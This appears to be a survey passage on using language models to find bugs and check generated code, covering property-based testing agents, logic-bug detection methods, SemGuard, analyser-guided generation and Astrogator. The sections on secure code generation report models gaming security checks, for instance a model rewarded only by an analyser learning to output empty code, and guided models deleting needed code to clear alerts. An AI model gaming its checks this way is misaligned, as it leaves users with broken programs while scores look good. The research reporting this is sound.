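Maaz and colleagues ran the agent with Claude Opus 4.1 on 100 packages. They picked 30 by hand, half of them from Python's standard library, and drew the other 70 at random from the 5,000 most downloaded packages. The agent worked through 933 modules and wrote 984 bug reports, with at least one for 84% of the modules.

Opus 4.1 scored all 984 reports, and two of the researchers then assessed only 50, drawn at random from the top-scoring 80%. They judged 28 (56%) to be valid bugs and 16 (32%) to be both valid and worth reporting. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for the share of valid reports is wide, from 42% to 70%. The two reviewers also often disagreed before they discussed the cases. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, so even people who had read the report and the code often found it hard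 to say whether odd behaviour was a bug.

A better ranking helped a great deal. The researchers wrote a new scoring guide, and Opus 4.1 used it to give 21 reports full marks. Of these, 18 were valid and 17 were worth reporting. But if about half of the 984 reports were valid, the agent had found several hundred bugs, and a developer who read only the top 21 would have missed nearly all of them.

The whole run cost $5,474, or $5.56 per report. Maaz and colleagues divide the cost per report by 56%, the share of sampled reports that were valid, to get about $10 per valid bug. They call this an upper bound, but the cost could be higher because the sample left out the lowest-scoring fifth of the reports. If none of those were valid, it would be about $12. Human review costs far more than either figure. In a second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5 on ten important packages, the team paid three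 experts to check the most serious reports. This took an average of an hour per bug, and the team dropped any bug that one of the experts was unsure about.

From the first phase, the researchers selected five bugs and reported them to the packages' maintainers:

| Function | Inferred rule | What the code did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| `wald` (NumPy) | Random numbers are never negative | Returned negative numbers for large means | Patch merged |
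| `slice_dictionary` (AWS Lambda Powertools) | The chunks together make up the original dictionary | Returned the first chunk every time | Patch merged |
| `calculate_label_colors` (Tokenizers) | The result is a valid colour code | Left out the closing parenthesis | Patch merged |
| `item_hash` (a CloudFormation plugin) | Different inputs get different hashes | Gave every list the same hash | Patch submitted |
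| `easter` (dateutil) | Easter is a Sunday in March or April | Returned a Friday for 2480 | Behaviour intended |

The first four are real faults, and two of them make the function nearly useless for some inputs. But a maintainer may have little use for many valid reports. Keles (2026) filed more than 500 bug reports in a month with the help of property-based testing, and wonders in *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?* how important a bug can be if billions of people have never run into it.

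### When the inferred rule is wrong

A counterexample proves that the program and the inferred rule disagree, but the rule may be the one that is wrong.

For the year 2480, the `easter` function returns 19 April when asked for the date in the old Julian calendar and 5 May when asked for Orthodox Easter in the modern Gregorian one. The agent objected that 19 April was a Friday and that 5 May was too late in the year. But the calendars are 16 days apart in 2480, so both dates refer to the same day, a Sunday. Python's date library treats every date as Gregorian, so it gave the wrong weekday for the Julian one. The maintainers replied that the behaviour was intended but agreed that it was confusing. The agent had also proposed a patch that raised an error whenever the date was not a Sunday in March or April, which would have stopped the function from returning correct dates.

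The test printed in this report also could never have failed, because it ignored every error, including its own failed assertions. The agent's self-review should have caught this. The evidence came from a separate script that printed the two dates.

Names can mislead the agent too. The web library `requests` contains a class called `LookupDict`, which is built on Python's dictionary type. The agent inferred that the class should behave like a dictionary and reported that it didn't. Somebody had raised the same complaint in 2022, and the maintainer had answered that the class was never meant to behave like a dictionary.

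A test based on a wrong rule can still find a real bug. The agent's test for `item_hash` required any two different lists to have different hashes. The function sorts the hashes of a list's elements before combining them, apparently so that order doesn't matter. A mistake in the sorting step replaced every list with an empty value, and the test exposed it. The agent's patch fixed the sorting, but the patched function still breaks the agent's rule because [0,1] and [1,0] get the same hash. The rule is too strong, and someone who trusted it would have gone on to change a function that now worked as designed.

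Maaz and colleagues acknowledge that when code relies on an unstated assumption, only the package's maintainers can decide which property is right. The agent writes the properties, but the maintainers still have to judge them, much as TiCoder's users judge proposed tests.

### What passing tests leave open

Even if every generated input obeys the rule, inputs that the test didn't try may still break it. Suppose one input in a thousand triggers a bug and the tool picks inputs independently at random. A run of 100 inputs misses the bug with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, and a run of 1,000 misses it about 37% of the time.

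The range of inputs can matter more than the number of inputs tested. The `wald` test failed because the agent had chosen means of at least 100 million. With means between 1 and 100, it would probably have passed no matter how long it ran.

matklad (2026), in *Finding Bugs*, discusses a bug in Rust's library for regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. An older version searched "zabb" for the pattern `.abb|b` and returned "b", although the whole of "zabb" matches. Another programmer's fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs, had missed this because it had no source of right answers to compare with. matklad wrote a fuzzer aimed at this kind of mistake and found both this bug and another one. As matklad admits, this is weak evidence for fuzzing, since the author knew in advance which bug to look for. But it shows that the first fuzzer's clean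 result said little about the library.

Newer models choose better test inputs. In *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra*, Luu asked agents to write software from a published standard and test it with a particular technique. When told to use fuzzing, GPT-5.6 Sol produced random inputs that mostly exercised the same parts of the program, while GPT-6 Astra produced structured inputs that found real bugs. Luu could not tell whether the better tests led to better programs, because Astra solved that task almost every time with any technique. On a harder task, several testing techniques seemed to help, but Luu ran each one only 25 times and warns against drawing strong conclusions from the differences.

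Better test inputs make a missed bug less likely, but covering every possible input takes a proof. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project that turned fuzz tests into theorems.

### Four ways to look for logic bugs

Fuzzers are most useful when a bug has an obvious effect, such as a crash. A logic bug breaks a rule that the program should follow, but the program usually keeps running with no sign of an error. To detect the bug, a tool needs some information about what the program is meant to do. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find such bugs. An oracle here is anything that can tell a right result from a wrong one.

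- In agentic code review, an agent reads the code, forms hypotheses about which rules it might break, and tries them out.
- In an informal correctness proof, the model argues in ordinary language that the code always obeys a rule. A step that doesn't hold up points to a possible bug. No proof assistant checks the argument.
- In fuzzing with a language model's help, the tool generates many inputs and the model supplies the checks on the results.
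- In symbolic execution, an engine runs the program with symbols in place of actual inputs and, like a bounded model checker, uses a solver to look for values that would break a rule.

*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the test set of 21 logic bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026. Nine came from the database SQLite, eight from image-png, a library for reading images, and four from the compression programs zstd and Brotli. The model received the source code from before the fix and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. A bug counted as found if at least one input gave different results in the original and fixed versions. The researchers ran each method three times on each bug and credited it with the bug if any run found it.

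In the "blind" trials, the model had only the source code and had to infer the rule. In the "informed" trials, the researchers also supplied the rule that the bug broke. With Claude Mythos 5, the numbers of bugs found were:

| Method | Blind | Informed |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
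| Fuzzing | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

The two simplest methods, which mainly require the model to read and reason, worked best. The model found even the 13 under symbolic execution while reading the code, and the symbolic execution engine confirmed only two of them.

Supplying the rule nearly doubled the score for code review and more than doubled it for informal proofs. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be in working out what the program should do, more than in finding an input that breaks a known rule. The comparison probably exaggerates this somewhat, because a rule chosen to match a known bug is also a clue about where to look.

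These scores measure detection but not false alarms, so a model could submit 999 useless inputs and one good one and still get full credit. The scoring also requires the repaired program, as did Endres and colleagues' count of the bugs that postconditions caught.

Newer models found more bugs in blind code review. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of this improvement may come from memory, since the bugs and their fixes were public. To check this, the researchers asked the models about the bugs without showing them the code. Antipov (2026) reports in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* that the newer models remembered some of them.

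Fuzzing is still useful for other kinds of bugs, despite succeeding only once here. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two tools that Google uses to find security holes in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Over six months, a system based on a language model found 45 and a fuzzer found 37. Only a quarter of the bugs turned up in both sets, although further experiments put the potential overlap at roughly 60%. Groß recommends using both tools.

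### New bugs in macOS, Linux and Rust

Antipov reports that the models also found 316 bugs outside the test set, in the old versions of the test programs. For these bugs, it is less of a worry that the models saw the answers in training. Developers already knew about or had fixed 189 of them, which is good evidence that those were real. Anthropic is reporting the other 127, and the developers may decide that some are intended behaviour, as dateutil's maintainers did.

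The researchers then turned to current software. In macOS, Claude found that any local user could change who owns system files and so take full control of the computer. The fault was in a helper program for the Finder, and Apple has fixed it. Hardware protection against memory errors would not have stopped the attack, because the attack doesn't involve one. Caliptra, an open design for a security chip, had a flaw that let an attacker swap the firmware after the chip checked it but before the chip loaded it. Its developers have fixed the flaw.

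Other finds were in tools meant to guarantee that programs are safe. The Rust compiler should reject any ordinary program that uses memory after releasing it, but Claude found one that it accepts, among several dozen ways to violate the language's type rules. Informal proofs also exposed more than a hundred violations in Linux's eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before they run inside the kernel. In one, present since 2020, the verifier assumed that a certain kind of pointer is never zero. This is true of the full 64-bit address, but the verifier also assumed it when a program compared only 32 bits, which can all be zero even if the full address isn't. It therefore approved programs that could read memory unsafely, and a local user could exploit this to gain more privileges.

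## SemGuard: a trained model that checks code as it is written

A property-based test needs a program that runs, so it can find a mistake only after the model has written the rest of the program. Language models write code one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and usually can't go back, so an early misreading of the task affects every later line. *SemGuard* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking the code while the model is still writing it. After each line, a small trained model reads the task and the unfinished program and estimates how likely the program is to be correct so far. If the estimate is too low, SemGuard deletes the line and the generating model writes it again. The check requires no tests and doesn't run the code.

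Unfinished programs are hard to judge. Suppose the user wants `remove_duplicates` to drop every copy of a repeated number, and the model has written this much:

```python
def remove_duplicates(numbers):
    result = list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))
```

The program is wrong if the next line is `return result`, because it keeps one copy, but right if the next line is `return [n for n in result if numbers.count(n) == 1]`. Strictly speaking, a partial program is wrong only if no continuation could satisfy the request, and almost any beginning has a continuation that could. An evaluator therefore has to estimate how the program is likely to continue.

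### Training data that mark the first wrong line

To train the evaluator, Wang and colleagues built a dataset called SemDiff from CodeNet, an archive of more than 14 million solutions to programming problems. They reran the solutions labelled correct and dropped any that failed. They kept solutions labelled incorrect only if they ran normally but gave a wrong answer. They then paired each wrong program with a correct one by the same person and kept only nearly identical pairs, in which more than 90% of the short token sequences found in either program appeared in both.

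If the two programs differ in one line, cutting both after that line gives two fragments that are identical up to their last line. A pair for the "drop all" request might look like this:

```python
# fragment labelled correct
result = []
for n in numbers:
    if numbers.count(n) == 1:

# fragment labelled wrong
result = []
for n in numbers:
    if numbers.count(n) >= 1:
```

If several lines differ, the first difference may be harmless, such as a renamed variable. In these cases DeepSeek-V3, a much larger language model, compared the two programs and identified the faulty line, so some labels depend on its judgement. The Python dataset contains 123,522 labelled fragments from 998 problems.

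The evaluator is a 1.3-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder, retrained to output the probability that a code fragment is correct. SemGuard runs it after every line from the second onwards and keeps the line if the score is above 0.5. Otherwise, it deletes the line and multiplies the probability of the line's first token by 0.8, which makes the model writing the code somewhat less likely to start the same way. A token with a probability of 60% drops to about 55% once the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. In one run, the line `C = []` scored 0.38, and its replacement, `for i in s:`, scored 0.76.

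SemGuard samples a line at most three times. If every version scores too low, it keeps the best one and moves on. It therefore always outputs a program, which may contain lines that the evaluator rejected.

### Results with four small code models

Wang and colleagues tested SemGuard on held-out SemDiff problems, on MBPP, on recent contest problems from LiveCodeBench, and on a Java version of SemDiff with its own evaluator. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt, without and with SemGuard:

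| Model | SemDiff | MBPP | LiveCodeBench | SemDiff-Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 30.3 → 38.1 | 53.9 → 58.2 | 7.7 → 10.0 | 33.6 → 42.5 |
| QwenCoder 7B | 30.8 → 38.3 | 61.6 → 64.2 | 8.6 → 10.9 | 33.9 → 40.9 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 21.1 → 25.8 | 44.3 → 49.2 | 6.7 → 8.7 | 30.3 → 34.9 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 15.3 → 18.1 | 38.7 → 43.2 | 5.6 → 8.3 | 22.1 → 26.4 |

The gains are consistent but modest. The paper's most striking figure, an improvement of 48.92%, is CodeLlama's rise from 5.6% to 8.3% on LiveCodeBench.

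The strongest competing method was ROCODE, which runs the finished program on the task's public tests. If a test fails, ROCODE goes back to a point where the model was uncertain about the next token and regenerates everything after it. Uncertainty is a poor guide to where the mistake is. On a problem about balancing brackets, ROCODE returned to line 3 although the error was in line 10. SemGuard did better in 13 of 14 comparisons on Python problems, usually by a small margin. With DeepSeek-Coder, it solved an average of about 46 of SemDiff's 120 test problems, compared with 43 for ROCODE. SemGuard got these results without access to the tests that ROCODE used. It took 13 seconds per problem, compared with 32.5 for ROCODE and 6 for ordinary generation.

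In ablations, Wang and colleagues changed one part of the system at a time and found that its performance depends heavily on the evaluator's accuracy. With a weaker evaluator of 770 million parameters, DeepSeek-Coder solved only 28.3% of the SemDiff problems, compared with 30.3% with no evaluator, so a bad learned check can be worse than none. Removing the penalty on the rejected token lowered the score with the larger evaluator from 38.1% to 33.3%.

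Many of the evaluator's rejections were mistaken. To count them, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-Coder try to complete each rejected fragment 100 times. If any completion passed the tests, the rejection counted as a false alarm. If none did, three graduate students examined the fragment. For most of the sampled problems, up to 40% of rejections were false alarms. The share was higher on MBPP, where a program of two or three lines gives the evaluator little code to judge. Wang and colleagues also warn that the evaluator becomes less reliable when the task description is very long and may miss mistakes in logic spread over several functions or files.

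All of these generating models are small and, as of December 2026, old: CodeLlama came out in 2023. Current agents write far longer programs and make fewer such mistakes. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on tasks ranging from filling in a function to rebuilding thousands of lines of a real project, and their code passed the functional tests on 74% to 91% of tasks. SemGuard's results don't show whether a small evaluator would detect the rarer and subtler errors of such models, or whether its false alarms would outnumber those errors.

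Later work on partial programs uses larger models as judges or trains the generating model to correct itself. In *Parallel Prefix Verification for Speculative Generation* (2026), a language model judges many unfinished versions of an answer at once. It is told to ignore missing code and to answer "Correct" when in doubt, which should reduce false alarms but increase missed errors. In *Autoregressive, Yet Revisable* (2026), Yang, Wei and colleagues trained models to interrupt themselves after writing something insecure. The model outputs a special token, copies the insecure passage and writes a replacement, and a simple program makes the substitution. About 1,000 examples from real vulnerabilities were enough to teach this behaviour. This approach avoids running a second model, but no other model checks the code if the generating model fails to recognise a weakness.

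### An analyser that runs after every line

A fixed set of rules can replace the evaluator. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) used the static analyser Semgrep, which examines code without running it. Semgrep looks for patterns that often indicate a security weakness, such as a call to `eval`, which executes whatever text it receives. The researchers ran Semgrep after each completed line, provided the partial program was valid Python, and tried two ways of responding to an alert.

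In the method they call Comment, the generating model states its intention before each block of code. An alert rolls generation back to the last such comment before the flagged line. The system then adds the analyser's message as a promise in the model's own voice, and generation resumes from there:

```python
# We will now read the uploaded XML file
# I will avoid this issue: <message from the analyser>
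```

In the other method, Steering, the system deletes the flagged line and everything after it, then adds the alert and a recommended fix to the user's message. The prompt includes an instruction to follow the recommendation only if it doesn't conflict with the task. If the same alert comes back, the program starts again from the beginning.

Guidance helped most with DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on RiskyPy, a set of 73 Python tasks chosen because their solutions tend to trigger alerts. Lunghi and colleagues also tested Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and rewrites its finished program without an analyser, and FDSP, in which it uses an analyser's report to repair the finished program.

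| Method | Works | Secure | Both | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 96.3% | 54.3% | 52.5% | 1× |
| Comment | 81.3% | 60.3% | 45.7% | 1.9× |
| Steering | 82.2% | 77.6% | 64.4% | 1.7× |
| Self-Refine | 89.5% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 18.3× |
| FDSP | 77.6% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 9.8× |

Steering did nearly as well as FDSP using less than a fifth of the tokens. But Self-Refine did about as well as Steering, so the model could make most of this improvement without static analysis, though it needed more tokens to do so. Steering also took 9.6 times as long as ordinary generation, because the analyser ran after every line and each alert restarted the request to the model.

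An LLM judge assigns the security scores on RiskyPy, so the evidence that the rule-based check helps depends on a learned one. To validate the judge, two experienced engineers labelled 50 of the programs, and they agreed on only 33. The judge agreed with each engineer slightly more often than they agreed with each other. That is reassuring about the judge, but the engineers' disagreement shows how unclear the meaning of "secure" is for these tasks.

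The gain did not extend to other models or tasks. Neither method significantly improved the results of the two older Qwen2.5 models. Results depended heavily on the repair an alert required. Replacing Python's standard XML parser with a safer one requires few other changes, and this rule helped two of the three models. Removing `eval` usually means restructuring the program. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash did this in 21 of 33 cases without breaking any working programs, whereas the larger Qwen model fixed 2 of 63 and broke 23.

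On BaxBench, a set of web applications that researchers test and then attack, Steering lowered DeepSeek's share of working and secure programs from 38.9% to 28.6%. The specification requires each server to listen on the address 0.0.0.0, which makes it reachable from other machines, but one of Semgrep's rules flags this setting. Human programmers tend to ignore false alarms like this one, but the models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, usually breaking the program, although the prompt told them to put the task first.

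### Secure because it does nothing

After Steering, attackers succeeded against 22% of the BaxBench applications, down from 32%, but attacks also fail when a server can't be reached. The alerts show the same effect. Steering cut the share of flagged applications from 34% to 4%, but the share that worked and had no alerts rose only from 43% to 45%, because nearly all of the alerts disappeared from programs that no longer worked.

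Security rules generally forbid certain behavior, and an empty program satisfies every such rule. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, found that methods for making models write safer code often satisfy these rules unintentionally by leaving out code the program needs. One task was to create files containing random numbers. DeepSeek-Coder's program worked but had a weakness in how it handled file paths. With CodeGuard+, which steers the choice of tokens towards secure code, the model produced only the imports and the function's header. Dai and colleagues also examined the cases in which four such methods had turned DeepSeek-Coder's working but insecure programs into secure but broken ones. Depending on the method, 60% to 92% of these programs had lost the vulnerable code. A few consisted of nonsense, such as the word "task" repeated.

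Published security scores can be high even when most of the programs don't work. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) tested PromSec, which rewrites the prompt until the generated code passes a static analyser. CodeQL, another static analyser, classified 98.5% of the resulting programs as secure, but only 13.3% were both secure and functional.

Training can make the problem worse, because it rewards whatever raises the score. In early experiments reported in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a model rewarded only for passing an analyser's checks learned to output empty code or comments.

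### What the evaluator and the analyser each miss

SemGuard's evaluator could not have learned to find the security weaknesses from its training data, which contain no information about them. CodeNet labels a program correct if it gives the right output. A program that reads XML with an unsafe parser gives the right output for ordinary files and does harm only when it reads a file that an attacker has prepared. Semgrep has no rule against `numbers.count(n) >= 1`, which is wrong only because it doesn't do what the user asked for. The evaluator reads the request, so it can reject this line, but it isn't guaranteed to.

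Semgrep always produces the same alerts for the same code, and anyone can look up the pattern that caused them. Some rule-based checks on partial programs also come with a proof. *AGDecode* (2026) applies its rules even when the model is partway through a word, and proves that it rejects a partial program exactly when no continuation could satisfy the rules. The proof covers only the rules as written, which may poorly describe what makes a program secure. On SecEvalPlus, the third benchmark that Lunghi and colleagues used, Semgrep and another analyser flagged at most 5.6% of the working programs that failed a security test. On BaxBench, attackers could exploit 39% of DeepSeek's flagged working applications and 41% of all its working ones, so an alert did not help predict whether an attack would succeed.

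The two checks could correct some of each other's mistakes. An evaluator given BaxBench's specification might reject a line that makes the server unreachable, even if an alert from the analyser had prompted it. But the checks would then conflict, and the system would need a way to choose between them. Lunghi and colleagues propose removing alerts that conflict with the task before they reach the generating model, or having the model either fix each alert or justify the flagged code from the specification. If a language model makes that decision, a persuasive but mistaken justification would let a real weakness through, however exact the analyser is.

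### Measuring security and function together

Separate scores for function and security say surprisingly little about how many programs have both. If F is the share of programs that work and S the share that are secure, the share that are both, B, can lie anywhere within these limits:

```
max(0, F + S − 1)  ≤  B  ≤  min(F, S)
```

For Steering on RiskyPy, F was 82.2% and S was 77.6%, so B had to be between 59.8% and 77.6%. Lunghi and colleagues measured 64.4%, close to the lower limit. An evaluation therefore has to run both checks on the same programs. It also needs tasks that can distinguish the two properties. According to *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), each task in the CWEval benchmark has two reference programs, one that passes only the functional tests and one that also passes the security tests. Together they show that a program can do the task without being safe and that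 a safe solution exists.

Yao and colleagues' system, REAL, combines the two checks during training. It rewards a model for passing functional tests and for code in which an analyser finds no weakness. They compared this with either reward alone, using a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and 164 security-sensitive tasks:

| Reward | Works | No alerts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.9% | 39.0% | 11.0% |
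| Tests only | 78.0% | 34.8% | 28.7% |
| Analyser only | 34.1% | 83.5% | 28.7% |
| Tests and analyser | 75.6% | 82.9% | 61.6% |

The combined reward lowered the score on each measure only slightly and more than doubled the share of programs that passed both. However, the final score uses the same kind of detector as the training, so 61.6% is probably too high. Lunghi and colleagues show that such scores can be misleading. On RiskyPy, four methods guided by an analyser significantly increased the share of working programs without alerts on all three models, but only two of these 12 gains were significant when the LLM judge assessed security instead.

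Unlike REAL, SecCoderX has a learned check, but uses it only for security and leaves function to fixed rules. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. A trained model with 8 billion parameters looks for vulnerabilities. The rules compare each new program with the one the code-writing model produced before training, and penalise it if it is more than 30% shorter or more than 50% longer. They also reward a similar structure, so an empty program scores badly. On a measure that counts security only to the extent that the code works, SecCoderX improved on the untrained models by about 10%, while earlier methods made them 14% to 54% worse. But length and structure are weak evidence of function. If the earlier program kept one copy of each repeated number when the user wanted every copy removed,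 the rules still reward the new program for resembling it.

Current agents score much lower when their code must be both functional and secure than when it only has to work. Wu and colleagues built the Last Secure Code Benchmark from 150 real vulnerabilities, with task descriptions that never mention security, and tested the agents' code with actual attacks. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both functional and secure for 25.1% of the tasks. Adding one sentence that asked for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 24.7% to 46.2% and hardly affected whether its programs worked.

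The agents did best where safety is part of writing careful code, such as checking that an index lies within a list. Where safety depended on an unstated policy, such as which data a reply must not reveal, fewer than 1% of attempts passed both sets of tests, and the added sentence barely helped. An evaluator that compares code with the request can't detect a breach of a policy that the request leaves out, and an analyser can't either unless somebody writes a rule for it.

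## Astrogator: checking server scripts against a formal request

Astrogator, a research tool from the University of Illinois and IBM, needs an exact statement of what the user wants, unlike SemGuard's evaluator and Semgrep. This statement is a short query in a formal language that reads almost like English, and the user confirms it. Astrogator works out what a generated script would do and compares this with the query. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, which was built for Ansible, a language for setting up servers. An Ansible script runs on one machine, the controller, which connects to other machines and changes them. Each step calls a module, a ready-made function with one job, such as copying a file.

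Mistakes in these scripts are hard to notice unless the user knows the target systems well. To install the Python package numpy for all users of a Debian server, a script must install `python3-numpy` through the system's package manager. On Red Hat, another version of Linux, three package names work, and so does Python's own installer, pip. Councilman and colleagues saw models use pip on both systems or use the wrong package name on Debian.

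### A query the user can read

These are three of the queries from their experiments:

```
if os is Debian based or os is RedHat based then install numpy
if os is Debian and reboot required then reboot
copy files with glob="*.war" from controller /backup to remote /tmp
```

Each instruction has a verb, a description and arguments, and conditions can determine which instructions apply. The queries contain no package names. The researchers manually filled in a knowledge base that maps "numpy" to the right package for each system and "bashrc file" to a path, so users don't have to confirm details they can't judge.

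A short query leaves a lot open. For example, `create directory at /srv/www` doesn't say who should own the directory. Councilman and colleagues describe the problem with two sets, which can be written like this:

```
U      the scripts that do what the user has in mind
S(q)   the scripts that satisfy the query q
```

Only the user can tell whether a script is in U, but a program can check whether it is in S(q). If the user wants everything the query requires, all of U lies inside S(q), and any script outside S(q) is wrong. A script inside S(q) can still be wrong, because it fills in details that the query leaves open. Astrogator lists these details, such as the owner the script sets for the directory, so that the user can approve or reject them.

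### One script from request to verdict

One request in the benchmark is "Copy the file /scratch/file.txt to /home/user/data.txt". The query is nearly the same:

```
copy file from "/scratch/file.txt" to "/home/user/data.txt"
```

For requests like this, all six language models in the study wrote scripts along these lines:

```yaml
- hosts: servers
  tasks:
    - ansible.builtin.copy:
        src: /scratch/file.txt
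        dest: /home/user/data.txt
```

Astrogator checks the script in four steps:

1. It translates the query into the State Calculus, a small language for describing changes to a machine. A machine's state consists of things that may or may not exist, such as files and users, and their properties, such as a file's contents.
2. It translates the script into the same language, using descriptions of Ansible's modules that the researchers wrote by hand. According to the description of `copy`, the source file is on the controller unless the script sets `remote_src` to true.
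3. A symbolic interpreter runs both translations, with symbols standing for unknown facts. If a program asks whether a file exists and nothing settles the answer, the interpreter follows both possibilities. For each path, it records what the program relied on and what it changed.
4. Unification looks for values of the script's symbols that make its changes match the changes in the query.

On the paths where the source file exists, the interpreter's results amount to this:

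| | Relies on | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The server has `/scratch/file.txt` with contents A | `/home/user/data.txt` on the server now has contents A |
| Script | The controller has `/scratch/file.txt` with contents B | `/home/user/data.txt` on the server now has contents B |

B is one of the script's symbols, so unification can set it equal to A. The changes then match, and Astrogator accepts the script on the assumption that the controller has a file with the same path and contents as the one on the server, which would rarely hold. The script is wrong because the researchers wanted the file copied from one place on the server to another. Adding `remote_src: true` makes the script rely on the server's file, as the query does, so Astrogator no longer needs the assumption.

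For every path of the query, unification requires at least one path of the script that is compatible with the same starting conditions and makes all the same changes. The script may also rely on other facts and make other changes, and Astrogator reports these. A script that only checks that a file already exists doesn't satisfy a query to create that file, because Astrogator compares the changes made, not the final state.

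A user who read the assumption about the controller could reject the script, but confirming the query would probably not have helped. Councilman and colleagues point out that a request like this could mean copying within the server, from the controller to the server, or from the server to the controller. A formal language that resembles English is easy to read, but it can hide this kind of ambiguity. The query repeats the request's wording, so a user could confirm it with any of the three meanings in mind, although the verifier gives it only one. The query language has the words "remote" and "controller" to distinguish the meanings, but this query doesn't use them.

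### Results on 1,260 scripts

The benchmark has 21 tasks, mostly taken from questions that people ask online about Ansible. Six models wrote ten scripts for each task, and the researchers ran the scripts on virtual machines to find out which ones worked. Only 334 of the 1,260 did. Astrogator's verdicts were:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 334 correct scripts | 277 (83%) | 57 (17%) |
| 926 wrong scripts | 70 (8%) | 856 (92%) |

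Of the 57 correct scripts that Astrogator rejected, 18 used features it doesn't support. Half of these ran shell commands, which can do almost anything and have no module description. Astrogator rejected the other 39 because its knowledge base made reasonable queries too strict, allowing only one answer when several were right. To set an environment variable, it required the line `LC_ALL=C`, although `LC_ALL="C"` also works. It rejected 22 of the 27 correct scripts for that task. It also accepted only one of the two valid paths to the program zsh.

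Of the 70 wrong scripts that Astrogator accepted, 61 would have worked under assumptions that were false on the test machines. The copying task accounts for 49 of the 70. Seven others did more than the user wanted. For example, the query said to create a file if it didn't exist, but some scripts also overwrote an existing file. The query didn't exclude this because unification allows extra changes. One of the remaining two errors occurred because a module behaved differently from the researchers' reading of its documentation. The module descriptions are part of Astrogator's trusted base, so a mistake in one can invalidate a verdict.

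About 80% of the scripts Astrogator accepted were correct, compared with 27% of all the scripts. Without the file-copying task, 93% of accepted scripts would have been correct, and Astrogator would have accepted only 2.4% of wrong scripts. But copying files is so common that users would often encounter this weakness.

These figures measure only the comparison between script and query. The researchers wrote every query themselves and accepted any script that unified, whatever it assumed. A user who read the lists of assumptions might have caught most of the 70 errors, but might also have stopped reading them carefully after a while. Councilman and colleagues suggest that language models could write the queries, but they didn't test this or whether users would notice a wrong query.

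The models were weak by current standards. Five had between 3 and 15 billion parameters, and the sixth was GPT-4. Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes in similar code. *IaC-Guard-V* (2026) tested repairs to infrastructure code, which also sets up servers and networks, and every repair was syntactically valid. But on the first attempt, only 32% to 50% fixed the reported problem without causing another. This rose to between 68% and 92% when the models could revise their repairs using the verifier's feedback. So it is still useful to check what such code does, although this verifier checked for known faults and didn't compare the code with a user's request.

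### Access rules that lose a condition

Access rules decide who may do what in an application. Here a lost phrase can expose private data. Suppose a hospital's policy is "Patients may view their own prescriptions", and a model translates it into Rego, the language of a widely used tool called Open Policy Agent:

```rego
allow if {
    input.subject.role == "patient"
    input.action == "view"
    input.resource.type == "prescription"
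}
```

The code compiles, but it lets every patient read every prescription. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, built two semantic guardrails against this kind of omission. Both are fixed rules that read the original policy text. If the text contains a phrase such as "their own records", the ownership guardrail requires the code to contain a condition like this:

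```rego
input.resource.owner == input.subject.id
```

If the text names a status, such as "pending" or "in transit", the status guardrail requires the code to test the resource's status. When a condition is missing, the guardrail sends a specific error message back to the language model.

The guardrails are part of a longer process, in which a language model first splits each policy into a decision, subject, action, resource, condition and purpose. The system checks these parts against the organisation's schema, which lists the terms that its rules may use. The model then writes the Rego code. A compiler checks the code, as does a linter, which looks for poor style and likely mistakes. The model has up to three rounds to fix the problems they report. Finally, the system generates one request that the rule should allow and another that it should refuse.

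Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy took 372 policy statements from ACRE, an established collection, and compared this process with a single prompt to the same Claude model:

| | Single prompt | Full process |
|---|---|---|
| Passed compiler, linter and both tests (372 policies) | 15.3% | 50.3% |
| Passed all four, where both methods produced code (77 policies) | 74.0% | 90.9% |
| Ownership condition missing | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0 of 5 |
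| Status condition missing | 4 of 9 (44%) | 0 of 9 |
| Prohibition without an explicit "deny" rule | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

The improvement from 15.3% to 50.3% comes mostly from the full process producing code for more policies. The single prompt produced code for only 77, and the gap on those is much smaller. The full process also rejected 166 of the 372 policies for lacking a clear subject, action or resource, although the researchers had selected the 372 because the collection's labels identified all three.

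The drops to 0% are based on five ownership policies and nine status policies. At the 95% confidence level, the true omission rate could still be as high as 45% for ownership policies and 28% for status policies. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the guardrails. They probably helped, because they check for the exact fault that the researchers counted, but the model in the full process had also identified each policy's conditions before writing any code, which may have prevented some of the omissions.

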